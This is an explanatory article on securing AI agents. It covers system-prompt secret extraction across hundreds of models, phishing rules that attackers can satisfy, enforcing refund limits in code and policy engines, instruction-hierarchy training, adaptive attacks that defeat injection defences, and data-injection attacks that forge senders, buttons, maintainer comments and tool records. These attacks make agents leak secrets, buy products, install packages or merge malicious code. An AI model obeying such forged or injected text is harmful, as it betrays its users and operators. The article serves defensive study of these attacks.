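The models came from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. Its catalogue on 6 October 2026 contained 363 models after the team removed duplicates. The agent got the code from 296 and failed with 50. The other 17 could not answer, for example because they produced only sound or were no longer listed. So 82% of the catalogue leaked the code, or 86% of the models that could answer.

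The agent tried each technique on all the remaining models, then dropped those that leaked. It first asked the models to translate their instructions into French, and 116 included the code in the translation, although the prompt specifically forbade that. A later request for the instructions in simpler English worked on another 67. Both techniques took a single message. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and got 59 more models to leak. In the last phase, the researcher directed it at the remaining models in roughly 2,700 conversations, and only one more leaked.

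| Developer | Some models that leaked | Some models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None |

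The newest models from the four American companies mostly did not leak the code. Later versions were not always safer, though. Several successors to GPT-5 leaked the code even though GPT-5 had not, so a shop that upgrades its model could make a secret less secure without changing the prompt.

These results show which models leaked at least once, but not how often a given attack works, because the team did not repeat each technique on each model. They also do not show that French is especially useful to attackers, since the agent tried French first, and the models that leaked most easily had already done so before it tried other languages. Models that did not leak had resisted only the techniques the agent tried. Serpa and colleagues used a meaningless code as the secret, and a model might guard a string more carefully if the prompt described it as a customer's card number. They did not test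 that, or agents with tools, documents or memory.

Counting only exact matches also misses leaks through refusals. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro was among the 50 models that did not reveal the code. It repeated a list of random three-character strings 20 times out of 20, but refused 8 times out of 20 when the researchers added the first three characters of the code to the list. In the same test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 times out of 20 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never refused. The instruction to protect the code thus gave part of it away, because an attacker who sees such refusals can tell that a guess is close. The attacker might then build up the whole code from fragments, though the researchers did not take the attack that far.

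A payment limit written into a prompt, like a secret, depends on the model following the prompt. Serpa and colleagues describe Freysa, a public contest in 2024 in which an agent guarded a prize fund under a rule never to transfer the money. The agent withstood 481 attempts by 195 people, but the 482nd message led it to pay out the whole $47,000.

### A phishing rule that attackers can satisfy

A rule in a prompt can also fail when the model follows it. Litvak (2026) studied agents that read incoming mail and decide whether to open the links, in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*. The danger is phishing, in which a fraudulent email leads its reader to a page that steals passwords. Litvak tested 11 models under each of 10 prompts on 2,000 invented emails, for a total of 220,000 decisions. Half of the emails were phishing and contained real malicious addresses.

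Six of the prompts differed mainly in attitude. One described a security-focused assistant that should err on the side of caution. With this prompt, the models let through 7% of the phishing on average but also blocked 57% of the legitimate mail. Another described an executive assistant whose busy boss did not want time wasted on excessive checks. With this prompt, they let through 55% of the phishing and blocked 26% of the legitimate mail. For one model, GPT-4o-mini, the share of phishing that got through ranged from under 1% to 97%. The request that came with each email also varied in wording. In a separate test on two Gemini models, which varied the two texts independently, the system prompt raised detection by 32 and 37 percentage points, and the request raised it by 1 and 11.

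Litvak then tried a prompt with a concrete rule. Phishing emails usually come from one domain and link to another, so Litvak instructed the model to base its decision primarily on whether the two matched. GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of the phishing with this prompt, up from an average of 33% with the first six, and blocked only 4% of the legitimate mail.

An attacker can defeat this rule for about $10 a year, by registering a domain and using it for both the sender's address and the link. The test set contained 73 emails of this kind, and GPT-4o-mini caught 30% of them. The averages for all 11 models show what the rule had done:

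| Prompt | Ordinary phishing caught | Phishing with matching domains caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to judge the link | 55% | 81% |
| Rule about matching domains | 85% | 43% |
| Err on the side of caution | 93% | 97% |

Models with no particular rule caught most of the 73 emails, so the emails were not especially hard to spot. With the rule, models let more than half through. In most of the answers long enough to include reasons, the model cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was genuine. Grok 4.1 Fast noticed a strange link in one email but decided that this "does not override domain consistency", treating the match as decisive even though the prompt had said "primarily".

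Litvak concludes that any feature an instruction gives special weight becomes a signal that attackers can exploit. An email's sender writes nearly everything the model reads, so if one feature decides the outcome, the sender has to get only that feature right. Attackers can find out which feature matters from a leaked prompt, or by sending test emails and seeing which get through.

"Any" is too strong, because the sender does not control every feature. He can choose his domain, but he cannot change the date he registered it or add himself to a company's list of suppliers. Writing the rule in code would not help either, because a program that compared the two domains would pass all 73 emails. The rule needs better evidence, which the software would have to fetch from somewhere other than the email.

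Litvak also tried to repair the rule within the prompt, by warning that attackers register their own domains and allowing the model to block a suspicious email despite a match. GPT-4o-mini then caught 77% of the 73 emails and blocked 8% of the legitimate email. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 96% with the same prompt, but blocked 68% of the legitimate email. The models could not look up a domain's age and judged it by its name. In one answer, GPT-4o-mini described an attacker-registered domain as "established".

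Most of these models were small or cheap, and current ones may do better. The low rate of false alarms is partly due to the test set, where 98% of the legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain. When Litvak tried the rule on 100 legitimate emails with links to other sites, such as shared documents, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72.

### Moving the refund rules into code

In September 2026 Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, published guidance for companies that already run agents or are building them. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes its main principle: "The model is never the control". The refund assistant shows what that involves. Its prompt limits refunds to 50 pounds and to the writer's own orders, but its two tools will fetch any order and pay any sum. The shop can rewrite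 them like this:

```
def get_order(session, number):
    return db.run("SELECT item, price, ordered_on, status "
                  "FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
                  number, session.customer_id)

def issue_refund(session, number, amount):
    order = orders.find(number, session.customer_id)
    if order is None or order.refunded:
        return refuse()
    if not 0 < amount <= min(order.price, 50):
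        return pass_to_staff()
    payments.refund(order.id, amount)
```

The `issue_refund` function now enforces the limit and makes the payment. The model still proposes an amount, so it can offer £10 for a chipped saucer, but anything above £50 or above the price of the order goes to a member of staff. Because the function pays only once per order, the model cannot get round the limit by splitting £80 into two payments of £40. The key to the payment service stays inside the function. The model never receives it, so a user cannot extract it by asking for a translation.

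Order lookups then run with the customer's rights. The surrounding software passes both functions the `session` that the mail gateway opened for the verified sender, and the model supplies only the order number and the amount. If an email causes the model to request a stranger's order, the database returns nothing. By Rittenhouse and Johnson's test, an agent acting for a person should not be able to open a record that the person could not open through the normal application. This also deals with the confused deputy problem, at least for lookups, because the assistant can no longer read orders that the customer can't.

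The third change is to filter the results before they enter the context. A full order record might include a staff note about suspected fraud, or the name of the neighbour who took in the parcel. The old `get_order` returned all of it and left the model to decide what to repeat, which is the task that 296 models failed in Nevan. The new one returns four fields. The filter also removes useful information, such as a courier's note that the box arrived crushed, which would help the model judge a claim. The shop could let that field through, but the note would then bring untrusted content into the context, and no list of permitted fields can make that content safe.

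Last comes a policy engine, a separate program that checks each tool call against written rules before the tool runs. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson call default-deny at this point the most critical pattern for securing agents. Default-deny means that the engine refuses every call unless a rule allows it. If a developer later connects a tool that deletes customer accounts and forgets to write a rule for it, the assistant cannot use it. The guidance names two systems for the purpose, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. In Cedar, which AWS developed, the shop's limit would look roughly like this:

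```
permit (principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
        resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 50 };
```

This repeats a check that `issue_refund` already makes. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* accepts that checks inside tools are more robust than prompts, but argues that they become hard to audit once a company scatters them across many tools. A shop with two tools may not need an engine, but a bank with two hundred would probably want its limits in one place, where an auditor can read them. Cedar also leaves out loops, which lets software analyse the rules mathematically. The software can find, for example, a rule that can never allow anything because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, but it can't detect that a limit of 500 was a typo for 50.

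A policy engine can enforce a rule reliably only if the facts it receives are correct. AWS distinguishes values from the customer's login, which the model cannot alter, from values that the model puts into the tool call. The refund amount is safe to check even though it comes from the model, because the shop pays the same amount that the engine checks. However, one of AWS's sample policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order but reads the order date from the tool call. If an email led the model to enter a later date, the engine would approve a refund that the policy was meant to forbid. The tool should look up the date in the shop's own records, just as `issue_refund` looks up the price.

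The engine also checks only the calls that pass through it, so it would not have stopped EchoLeak, where the data left in the address of an image that the browser loaded. Rittenhouse and Johnson add a human checkpoint for actions with serious consequences, however confident the system is. The shop should use the checkpoint only for the few refunds above £50, to avoid what AWS calls approval fatigue.

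### What to leave in the prompt

The 50-pound limit can also stay in the prompt. The model can then explain it to customers and will spend less time on requests that `issue_refund` would reject. If the limit leaks, customers learn a number that the shop could print on its website. The prompt is also the right place to set the assistant's tone, describe what each tool does, and explain when to ask the customer a further question. Litvak's results show that such wording strongly affects a model's decisions, so it should be written and tested carefully. The effect varies between models, so the shop should retest the prompt whenever it changes the model.

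Some rules have no equivalent in code. "Refund only if the complaint is reasonable" is one, because no database field records whether a complaint is reasonable. The shop could approximate it by requiring a photograph of the damage, which would be easy to program, but the customer supplies the photograph and could take it from the internet, much as Litvak's attackers supplied matching domains. The number of refunds a customer has had this year is better evidence because it comes from the shop's own records, but the shop can infer little from it about whether this mug arrived cracked.

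The model can therefore keep that judgement, provided a mistake costs little. Serpa and colleagues advise against letting a model alone decide anything consequential, because the material it judges may contain an injection. One £50 refund is hardly consequential, but a thousand would be. Code can cap the number of refunds per customer each year and the total the assistant pays out each day, and send any requests beyond those limits to staff.

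Rules about what the assistant may promise are harder to enforce, because a promise needs no tool call. In 2023 a visitor told the sales chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said, and it accepted $1 for a new Tahoe as a "legally binding offer". A check in a payment function would not have helped, because the chatbot didn't need one to make the promise. The refund shop can reduce this risk by having ordinary code write the refund confirmation after `issue_refund` succeeds, and by telling customers that only this message counts. The assistant could still promise £400 in its own words, and staff would then have to explain to the customer why the money was not coming.

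## Models trained to rank instructions by their source

With the 50-pound limit moved into `issue_refund`, the model still decides whether a complaint deserves a refund, and an email can still contain instructions about how to decide. AI companies try to protect these decisions by training their models to rank instructions by source, so that the shop's system prompt outweighs a customer's email when the two conflict. If the training always worked, the trust boundary would lie inside the model, and the model would be the enforcement point.

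### The 2024 instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues described how they trained an OpenAI model to rank instructions by their source. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program, even a stranger's, with full rights. They ranked the system prompt highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier output and tool results.

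The researchers wanted the model to follow instructions ranked below the system prompt when they fit the developer's instructions, and they called such requests aligned. For example, a developer's car sales bot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, which the researchers called a misaligned request, it should go on selling cars.

To produce aligned examples, researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish. They then split up each request, putting "write a poem" at one level of the ranking and "use Spanish" at another, and trained a model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system prompt.

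The researchers trained the model to respond to prompts containing misaligned instructions as if those instructions were absent. For tasks such as translation, they first collected answers by adding a warning to treat any commands in the text as part of the text. They discarded the examples where the injection worked despite the warning, then trained the model on the rest with the warning removed, so that it learned to handle injected commands correctly without being warned.

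For web browsing, they trained another model to write injections, rewarding it when its injections confused the model under attack. They put these injections into search results and used the answer based on the clean results as the training target. In this part of the training, they treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned.

Wallace and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version trained without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks improved on every main test, by up to 63%. They had deliberately left some attacks out of the training, including jailbreaks (requests designed to get past a model's safety training) and injections through tools other than the browser. Resistance to these rose by up to 34%, so the training generalized beyond the attacks it covered. Simply describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much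 less well.

The trained model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks and more innocent questions about its system prompt. The researchers expected that more data would fix this. They wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

### The ranks in current specifications

AI companies now publish documents that describe the behaviour they train for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, has six levels of authority:

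| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which nobody can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a message it adds |
| Developer | The company that builds the application |
| User | The person who uses it |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context can override |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's earlier messages, quoted text and images |

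OpenAI's "system" level is reserved for OpenAI, so the refund shop's system prompt would rank as a developer instruction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher-ranking one. Guidelines are easy to override; a user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly permits swearing.

Tool results can still gain authority if someone ranked higher delegates it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to carry out the security updates on a company wiki, but an attacker has changed the page to include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrator rights. The model should stop and ask the user about these steps. The ranking alone is not enough to make the model ask, because the user told it to follow the page. The model also has to notice that the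 instructions are strange.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the developers who build on its models) and users. Claude should usually trust them in that order, but Anthropic writes that this is "not a strict hierarchy", since users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals. Claude should treat an instruction in an email as information to consider when deciding what the user would want.

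Anthropic applies the same principle to teams of agents. When one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, but it treats their reports as information rather than instructions. An agent that has read a malicious web page should therefore have no authority over the agent that sent it there.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its constitution. Published research has also covered simpler rankings than OpenAI's. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains five levels and states that no earlier published method went beyond three or four.

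A ranking also depends on correct labels. If an application pastes a customer's document into a message, it needs to mark where the document starts and ends. The Model Spec mentions a format for untrusted text, but in the OpenAI forum thread *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a developer had to ask how to write it.

Better training makes labelling mistakes more serious. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to respect a privileged label will give more influence to whatever text carries it. If an application mistakenly files a stranger's text under a privileged role, or lets the stranger forge a role marker, the stranger's text gains that influence. Even ordinary training data can teach a model to respect the label, because in most recorded conversations the model follows the system prompt.

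### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study in which adaptive attacks got past four filters, also tested models trained to resist injection. In its automated attacks, software repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to the attacker's aim, and used the best to write new ones. For each of the 12 defences, the team picked the method they thought most likely to break it. They reported the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.

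A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models. The adaptive search raised that rate to 96%. Another method, StruQ, trains a model to take its instructions from one part of the prompt and treat the other part as data, which is close to a two-level hierarchy. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case the team tried.

Most of the attacks on trained models worked by imitating system-level instructions. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label. Training had taught the models to prioritise system instructions but not to recognise fake ones reliably.

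Defences that only change the prompt did no better. One separates trusted text from the rest with special markers, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against both at rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool calls in both runs, the tool results must have prompted them, not the user, so MELON reports an injection. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases without information about how it worked, and in 95% with that information, because the attack texts could then instruct the model not to carry out the attack when it was summarising.

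A fixed list of attacks doesn't test how a model handles attacks designed for it, because those on the list were written for other targets. A developer who trains a model on known attacks and tests it on similar ones learns how well it recognises those attacks, but an attacker will study the defence and write new ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Their own search was also an incomplete test. It succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of scenarios, while the human contestants collectively broke every one.

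In earlier research on image recognition, the only training that produced meaningful resistance to attacks kept generating new ones as the model changed, and it helped only against the types of attack used in training. Language models may need similar training, but searching possible sentences for attacks is much harder than searching small changes to an image.

These rates do not predict how often real attacks succeed. The researchers allowed themselves a great deal of computing power and many attempts, and their software could see a filter's confidence score while attacking it, whereas a stranger who emails a company's assistant may never see a reply. The 12 defences did not include OpenAI's own instruction hierarchy.

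### A source label on every token

Part of the weakness is that a role marker is itself a token in the sequence, so the model must keep track of which role applies to the thousands of tokens that may follow it. Wallace and colleagues suggested that future models could use a separate embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network) for each level of the ranking.

In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) trained models to rank instructions by their source. The application gives every token one of four numbers, called rings. Ring 0 is for the system prompt, ring 1 for the model's own output, ring 2 for the user and other trusted sources, and ring 3 for untrusted content. The ring number is a provenance label, a machine-readable mark that records where data came from and follows it through later processing. The model receives the text and a parallel list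 of ring numbers, so an attacker who writes an email cannot change its ring through the wording.

Zhang and colleagues changed the network in two places. At the start, it adds an embedding for the ring to the embedding of the token:

```
x(i) = token(i) + α × origin(ring of i)
```

The number `α` is learned in training. It keeps the ring's contribution from fading when the network rescales the result.

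The other change is to attention. An ordinary transformer scores how relevant token `j` is to token `i` from their contents alone. The new version adds a number that depends only on their rings:

```
score(i, j) = match(i, j) + B(ring of i, ring of j)
```

`B` is a table of 16 learned numbers that every layer shares. It starts with large negative values where ring 1 or ring 2 attends to ring 3, and zeros everywhere else. The network turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so even a value of −5 multiplies a token's weight by about 0.007 before the network rescales the weights to add up to one. Very little of an untrusted email would then reach the answer directly.

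The team retrofitted four small open models, first with 105,000 general examples to get them used to the new parts and then with 60,200 examples about injection. As a comparison, they trained the same models on injection examples without the rings. Both versions let through fewer than 1% of attacks similar to those in the training. The difference appeared on unfamiliar tasks and attacks. On the largest of these tests, the attack success rates for the three bigger models were:

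| Model | Original | Trained without rings | Trained with rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% |

Zhang and colleagues also ran two automated attacks that could use Llama's weights to optimise the text. These succeeded 1.4% and 1.6% of the time with the rings, compared with about 50% on the original model. This is good evidence, but the tests did not include the kind of attack that Nasr and colleagues found most effective. One of the two attacks, GCG, uses the network's gradients to search for strings of tokens, and Nasr and colleagues call this type of method unreliable against language models. They recommend using human attackers and attacks that rewrite ordinary text, but Zhang and colleagues tried neither.

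When the team set the table `B` to zero in the finished Llama model, attacks in the unfamiliar tests succeeded between 68% and 90% of the time, far more often than on the original. So the resistance came almost entirely from the attention penalty. The remaining ring embeddings did not help much by themselves, though a model trained without the penalty might have learned to use them better.

A harder problem is that the researchers labeled only the planted instruction in the training data as ring 3 and left the document around it in ring 2. An application cannot do this with a real email, because it knows who sent the email but not which sentences are malicious. It would have to put the entire email in ring 3, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the network then suppresses the legitimate content too. A mail assistant built this way might resist EchoLeak but fail to report the price in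 a supplier's offer.

The test of ordinary performance uses 805 general requests and no untrusted documents, so it does not measure that loss. A judging model rated the retrained models about as good as the originals or better, except for Mistral, which won 43% of its comparisons.

The attention penalty is also weaker than a parameterised query because it reduces the weight of untrusted text, but not to zero. Xu, Li and colleagues proved in their work on Sightline that text with a small weight can still determine the output.

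### Signs that an agent ought to follow

Even if an application labelled every token correctly, its developer would have to decide how the model should treat instructions from untrusted sources. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore all such instructions, which is sensible for search results but dangerous for a self-driving car.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied agents that plan their actions from images. In their example, a sign that says "turn right" might lead traffic around a roadblock or into a car park the passenger doesn't want to visit, or someone might have put it up to send the car over a cliff. The words are the same in each case, and the agent has only the camera image to judge them by. The researchers call this problem trust boundary confusion, meaning that the agent cannot reliably tell which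 should prevail when the user's request conflicts with an instruction in the surroundings.

The researchers tested seven models on editing pictures and planning a household robot's actions. They added a line of text to each picture. Some lines were helpful, such as a notice that the microwave was out of use, and others were misleading, such as an instruction to throw the user's credit card in the bin. The researchers counted a model as following the text if its plan was closer to the goal in the text than to the user's goal.

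Most of the models could read the added text well, but reading it did not mean using it. The researchers then added two helper models. One copied out any instructions it found in the scene, and the other decided whether the user's request or the sign should prevail. Five of the seven models show the range of results:

| Model | Helpful text followed | Misleading text followed | Helpful, with helpers | Misleading, with helpers |
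|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 8% | 99% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 5.5% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 11.5% | 98% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 3% | 0% | 38% | 0% |

GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions in the picture, but it also ignored nearly everything else written there, including the warnings. GPT-4o followed a few misleading instructions and most of the helpful ones, which may well be safer for a robot in a kitchen. A test that counted only attacks would still give GPT-5 a perfect score, so resistance to attack and attention to warnings have to be measured together. These are all old models by now, so their individual scores matter less than the need to measure both.

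Chang and colleagues' claim that their helpers preserve more than 95% of helpful cues holds for the four commercial models but not for the three open ones, where the figures were 91%, 90% and 38%.

Neither helper was enough on its own. With only the helper that copied out the text, Gemini followed misleading instructions 36% of the time, presumably because copying made the text more prominent. With only the judge, Gemini followed almost no instructions of either type.

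Even with both helpers, the decision depends on whether a sign seems plausible. The researchers classified their texts as helpful or misleading by what would happen if the agent followed them, but an agent on the road has to guess the outcome before it acts. A prankster's "road closed" sign can look exactly like the council's. The agent could do better by checking the council's published list of closures, which the prankster cannot edit, but many signs aren't on any list.

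The same difficulty exists in text. If a user asks an agent to install a program, the agent has to follow commands in an installation guide written by a stranger. OpenAI's idea of delegated authority fits this case well, but not completely. The user has given the guide's author authority over the installation but probably not over the rest of the computer, and a model that relies on its training has to work out where that authority ends.

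### How far to rely on a trained ranking

There is a good case for training models this way. Wallace and colleagues found that the gains extended to attacks left out of the training. The newest American models in the Nevan study mostly kept the code secret, though many older ones revealed it, and researchers have measured a near-zero rate of instruction injection on GPT-5.2. A trained ranking can also cover behaviour that no tool controls. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user orders a car sales bot to sell a car for $1, and the bot is supposed to decline. Better training might have stopped the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot from promising to sell a car at that price.

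The case against relying on it is that a boundary has to hold against whoever tries hardest. Suppose an injected email gets past the refund assistant's training with probability `p`, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of `n` emails succeeds is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If `p` is 5%, an attacker needs about 45 emails for a 90% chance of success. If better training cuts `p` to 0.1%, a single email is fifty times less likely to succeed, and the attacker needs about 2,300, which gives the shop much more time to notice. But sending 2,300 emails is easy, and the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* learned from each failure, so they would need fewer.

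The shop also cannot find out what `p` is. It can measure the rate only for attacks it has thought of, on the model it uses today, and the next version may behave differently. This is why David C of the NCSC wants the safeguards outside the model, however well the training works.

Wallace and colleagues would not object to that, since they describe their method as complementary to outside safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action. The disagreement is over how much a developer can leave to the model alone, which depends on how much an attacker can gain from one successful attack. The refund shop can tolerate an occasional success because of the £50 limit in `issue_refund`. Without that limit, a single attack could empty the payment account.

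## Agent data injection: forged senders, buttons and tool results

A model can rank its instructions correctly and still be wrong about who sent an email. Suppose the refund assistant's model ignores every command in a customer's message, as it was trained to, but uses the sender's address to decide whose order to look up. An attacker who makes the model misread that address can reach someone else's order without giving it any command. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) named this kind of attack agent data injection and carried it out against products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

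### Two kinds of data

Most defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data. Choi and colleagues further divide the data into trusted and untrusted. Trusted data comes from the tool or from the agent's own software. Examples are the sender's address that the mail service recorded, the number that a browser agent assigned to a button, and the record of which tools the agent has called. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can write, such as the subject and body of an email. The two arrive together. For example, a single email record contains both a sender the attacker can't change and a body he can write freely.

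Let `I` stand for the instructions, `T` for the trusted data, `U` for the untrusted data and `A` for the attacker's text. The attacker can add `A` only to `U`. The team's two formulas, slightly simplified, describe what a successful attack does:

```
Instruction injection:   model(I, T, U + A)  ≈  model(I + A, T, U)
Data injection:          model(I, T, U + A)  ≈  model(I, T + A, U)
```

The plus sign again means joining text, and `≈` means the model produces almost the same output. The left side is the same in both lines because the attacker does the same thing in both cases. In an instruction injection, the model behaves as if the user or developer had written the attacker's text. In a data injection, it behaves as if the mail service or the agent's own software had produced that text, so the agent continues the user's task using facts the attacker chose.

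Defences often assume that inputs have already been sorted into trusted and untrusted. *SecPO* (2026), a training method against injection, assumes it is usually clear which inputs an agent can trust, such as an email from someone you know. That works if ordinary code checks the sender. But if the model infers the sender from the text, an attacker can forge the sender's identity to make a malicious email look trusted.

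### Why escaping is not enough

Tools usually pass data to the model in a text format such as JSON, which uses quotation marks, colons and braces to show where each field and record begins and ends. A customer's email might look like this:

```
{"sender": "tom@example.com",
 "body": "The label says \"fragile\" but the mug is cracked."}
```

The backslashes escape the quotation marks in the body, which means they tell a parser, the part of a program that reads structured text, that these marks belong to the message and do not end it. Escaping also works against SQL injection if the database and the escaping code follow the same rules, because an escaped quotation mark cannot end a value. The injection also fails if the attacker gets one character wrong.

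In a data injection, the attacker writes an email whose body imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with a different sender. The tool escapes the punctuation correctly, so a parser would read one email with a strange body. But the model often reads it as two emails and treats the forged sender of the second as real.

The model has no parsing step that keeps track of which quotation mark is open. It has learned from a great deal of text that such punctuation usually separates fields, and it presumably applies that knowledge to sloppy punctuation too. This tolerance is useful when a customer sends a badly formatted list. It also means that the attacker's punctuation can be wrong. Choi and colleagues tried several substitutes on GPT-5.2, with these results on JSON:

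| Marks in the forged record | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Escaped double quotes | 41.8% |
| Single quotes | 42.6% |
| Curly quotes | 43.3% |
| Dollar signs in place of quotes | 38.8% |
| Escaped quotes, with round brackets in place of braces | 35.8% |

The structure of the record mattered more than the marks. Across the six models in the study, complete forged records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20% for stray fields that did not form a proper record.

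Work on roles offers a possible explanation. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigned to each piece of text. When they relabelled passages of the model's own reasoning as the user's words, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 85% that the model took the passages for its own reasoning. If wording can outweigh a label on a whole message, it is not surprising that a convincing record can outweigh a backslash. This is an analogy, though, because Ye and colleagues studied roles, not fields inside a record.

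Exact punctuation did matter on web pages. The browser tools in the study did not escape their own marks, so an attacker could copy them exactly, and every forged button then succeeded against GPT-5.2. When the attacker used substitute marks, the success rate dropped to between 20% and 53.3%. Escaping would therefore have helped there, but not enough to rely on.

### A wrong click

Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser can operate a web browser for their users. Before a page reaches the model, ordinary code reduces it to a numbered list of texts, links and buttons. The code also keeps a private table matching each number to the real element on the page. When the model outputs a command to click number 7, the code looks up 7 in the table and clicks whichever element is listed there.

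Choi and colleagues built a test shop and posted a product review that imitated an entry in this list. The fake entry described a "Read More" button but carried the number of the real "Buy Now" button. They could predict that number because the agents numbered the page's elements in order. When they asked Claude in Chrome to summarise the reviews, the model issued a click on "Read More" to see more of them. The code looked up the number and clicked "Buy Now", which bought the product.

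The table was correct throughout, and the code clicked what the model requested, but nothing checked that the model had taken the number from the code's own list. In *Agent Data Injection*, Choi compares the attack to cross-site scripting, in which a visitor leaves a program in a web page and other visitors' browsers run it. Web developers learned to keep visitors' text from running as code in a browser, but that defense doesn't protect an agent from a misleading review, because the review needs no code.

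### A forged maintainer

The other two demonstrations used Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, agents that write and run software on a programmer's computer. Programmers often find bug fixes in public discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone can comment there, so a careful programmer tells the agent to apply only the fix that the project's maintainer suggested.

GitHub returns each comment with its author's name and role. The attacker posted a comment containing a fake second comment, in which a maintainer appeared to recommend installing a certain package. The agents treated the fake comment as genuine and tried to install the package, which could have run any code the attacker put in it. The attack worked whether GitHub's tool returned JSON or plain text.

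This demonstration is close to an instruction injection, because the forged comment contains a command and the agent runs it. It differs because the user had asked for a command from a maintainer, so the agent was right to look for one.

An ordinary security review could easily miss the problem. In STRIDE, the checklist applied earlier to Copilot, a forged author counts as spoofing, so a reviewer would ask whether someone can post under a maintainer's name. No one can, because GitHub checks the login and records the author correctly. The forgery happens later, when the model reads the reply. A data flow diagram puts the author's name and the comment on the same arrow, so it shows no boundary between them.

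### A forged review

Programmers also ask agents to review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The agent normally fetches the description, then the changed lines, reads them and decides whether to merge the change.

In the team's attack, the description contained a fake tool-call record that imitated those made by the agent's software. The record falsely showed that the agent had already fetched the changed lines and that they contained a harmless improvement to a password field. The real change added a script to the login page. The model treated the review material as complete, never fetched the real lines, and requested a merge.

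The usual safeguard against strangers producing reserved role tokens does not cover every token that marks a tool call. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) tested forged tool responses on four open models. The attack succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often when the forgery contained the real tokens than when the same characters reached the model as ordinary text. Forged tool responses were still much less effective than forged system messages on all four models.

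The agent's software could have caught this forgery without analyzing any code, because it runs the tools and can record each call. A deterministic check could block a merge unless the software's own log shows that it fetched the current version of the changed lines. This would ensure that the model had received those lines, though it might still misjudge them.

Choi and colleagues also got ChatGPT and Claude to misidentify the sender of an email. In Slack, a workplace chat service, an ordinary member made Claude Code attribute a message to the channel's administrator.

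### What the user approved

Most of these products asked their users for permission before acting. Claude in Chrome's request showed the website and that Claude wanted to click on it, but not which button. The user had asked for a summary that might well require a few clicks, so they had no reason to refuse.

The coding agents displayed more, which in one case made matters worse. Claude Code showed the installation command with a note, written by the model, that repeated the forged claim that the maintainer had suggested the package. For the pull request, Claude Code showed the merge command, a description with the request's number, and the model's reasoning that the change looked good. A programmer who opened the pull request on GitHub would have seen the real lines, but then the agent would have saved little work.

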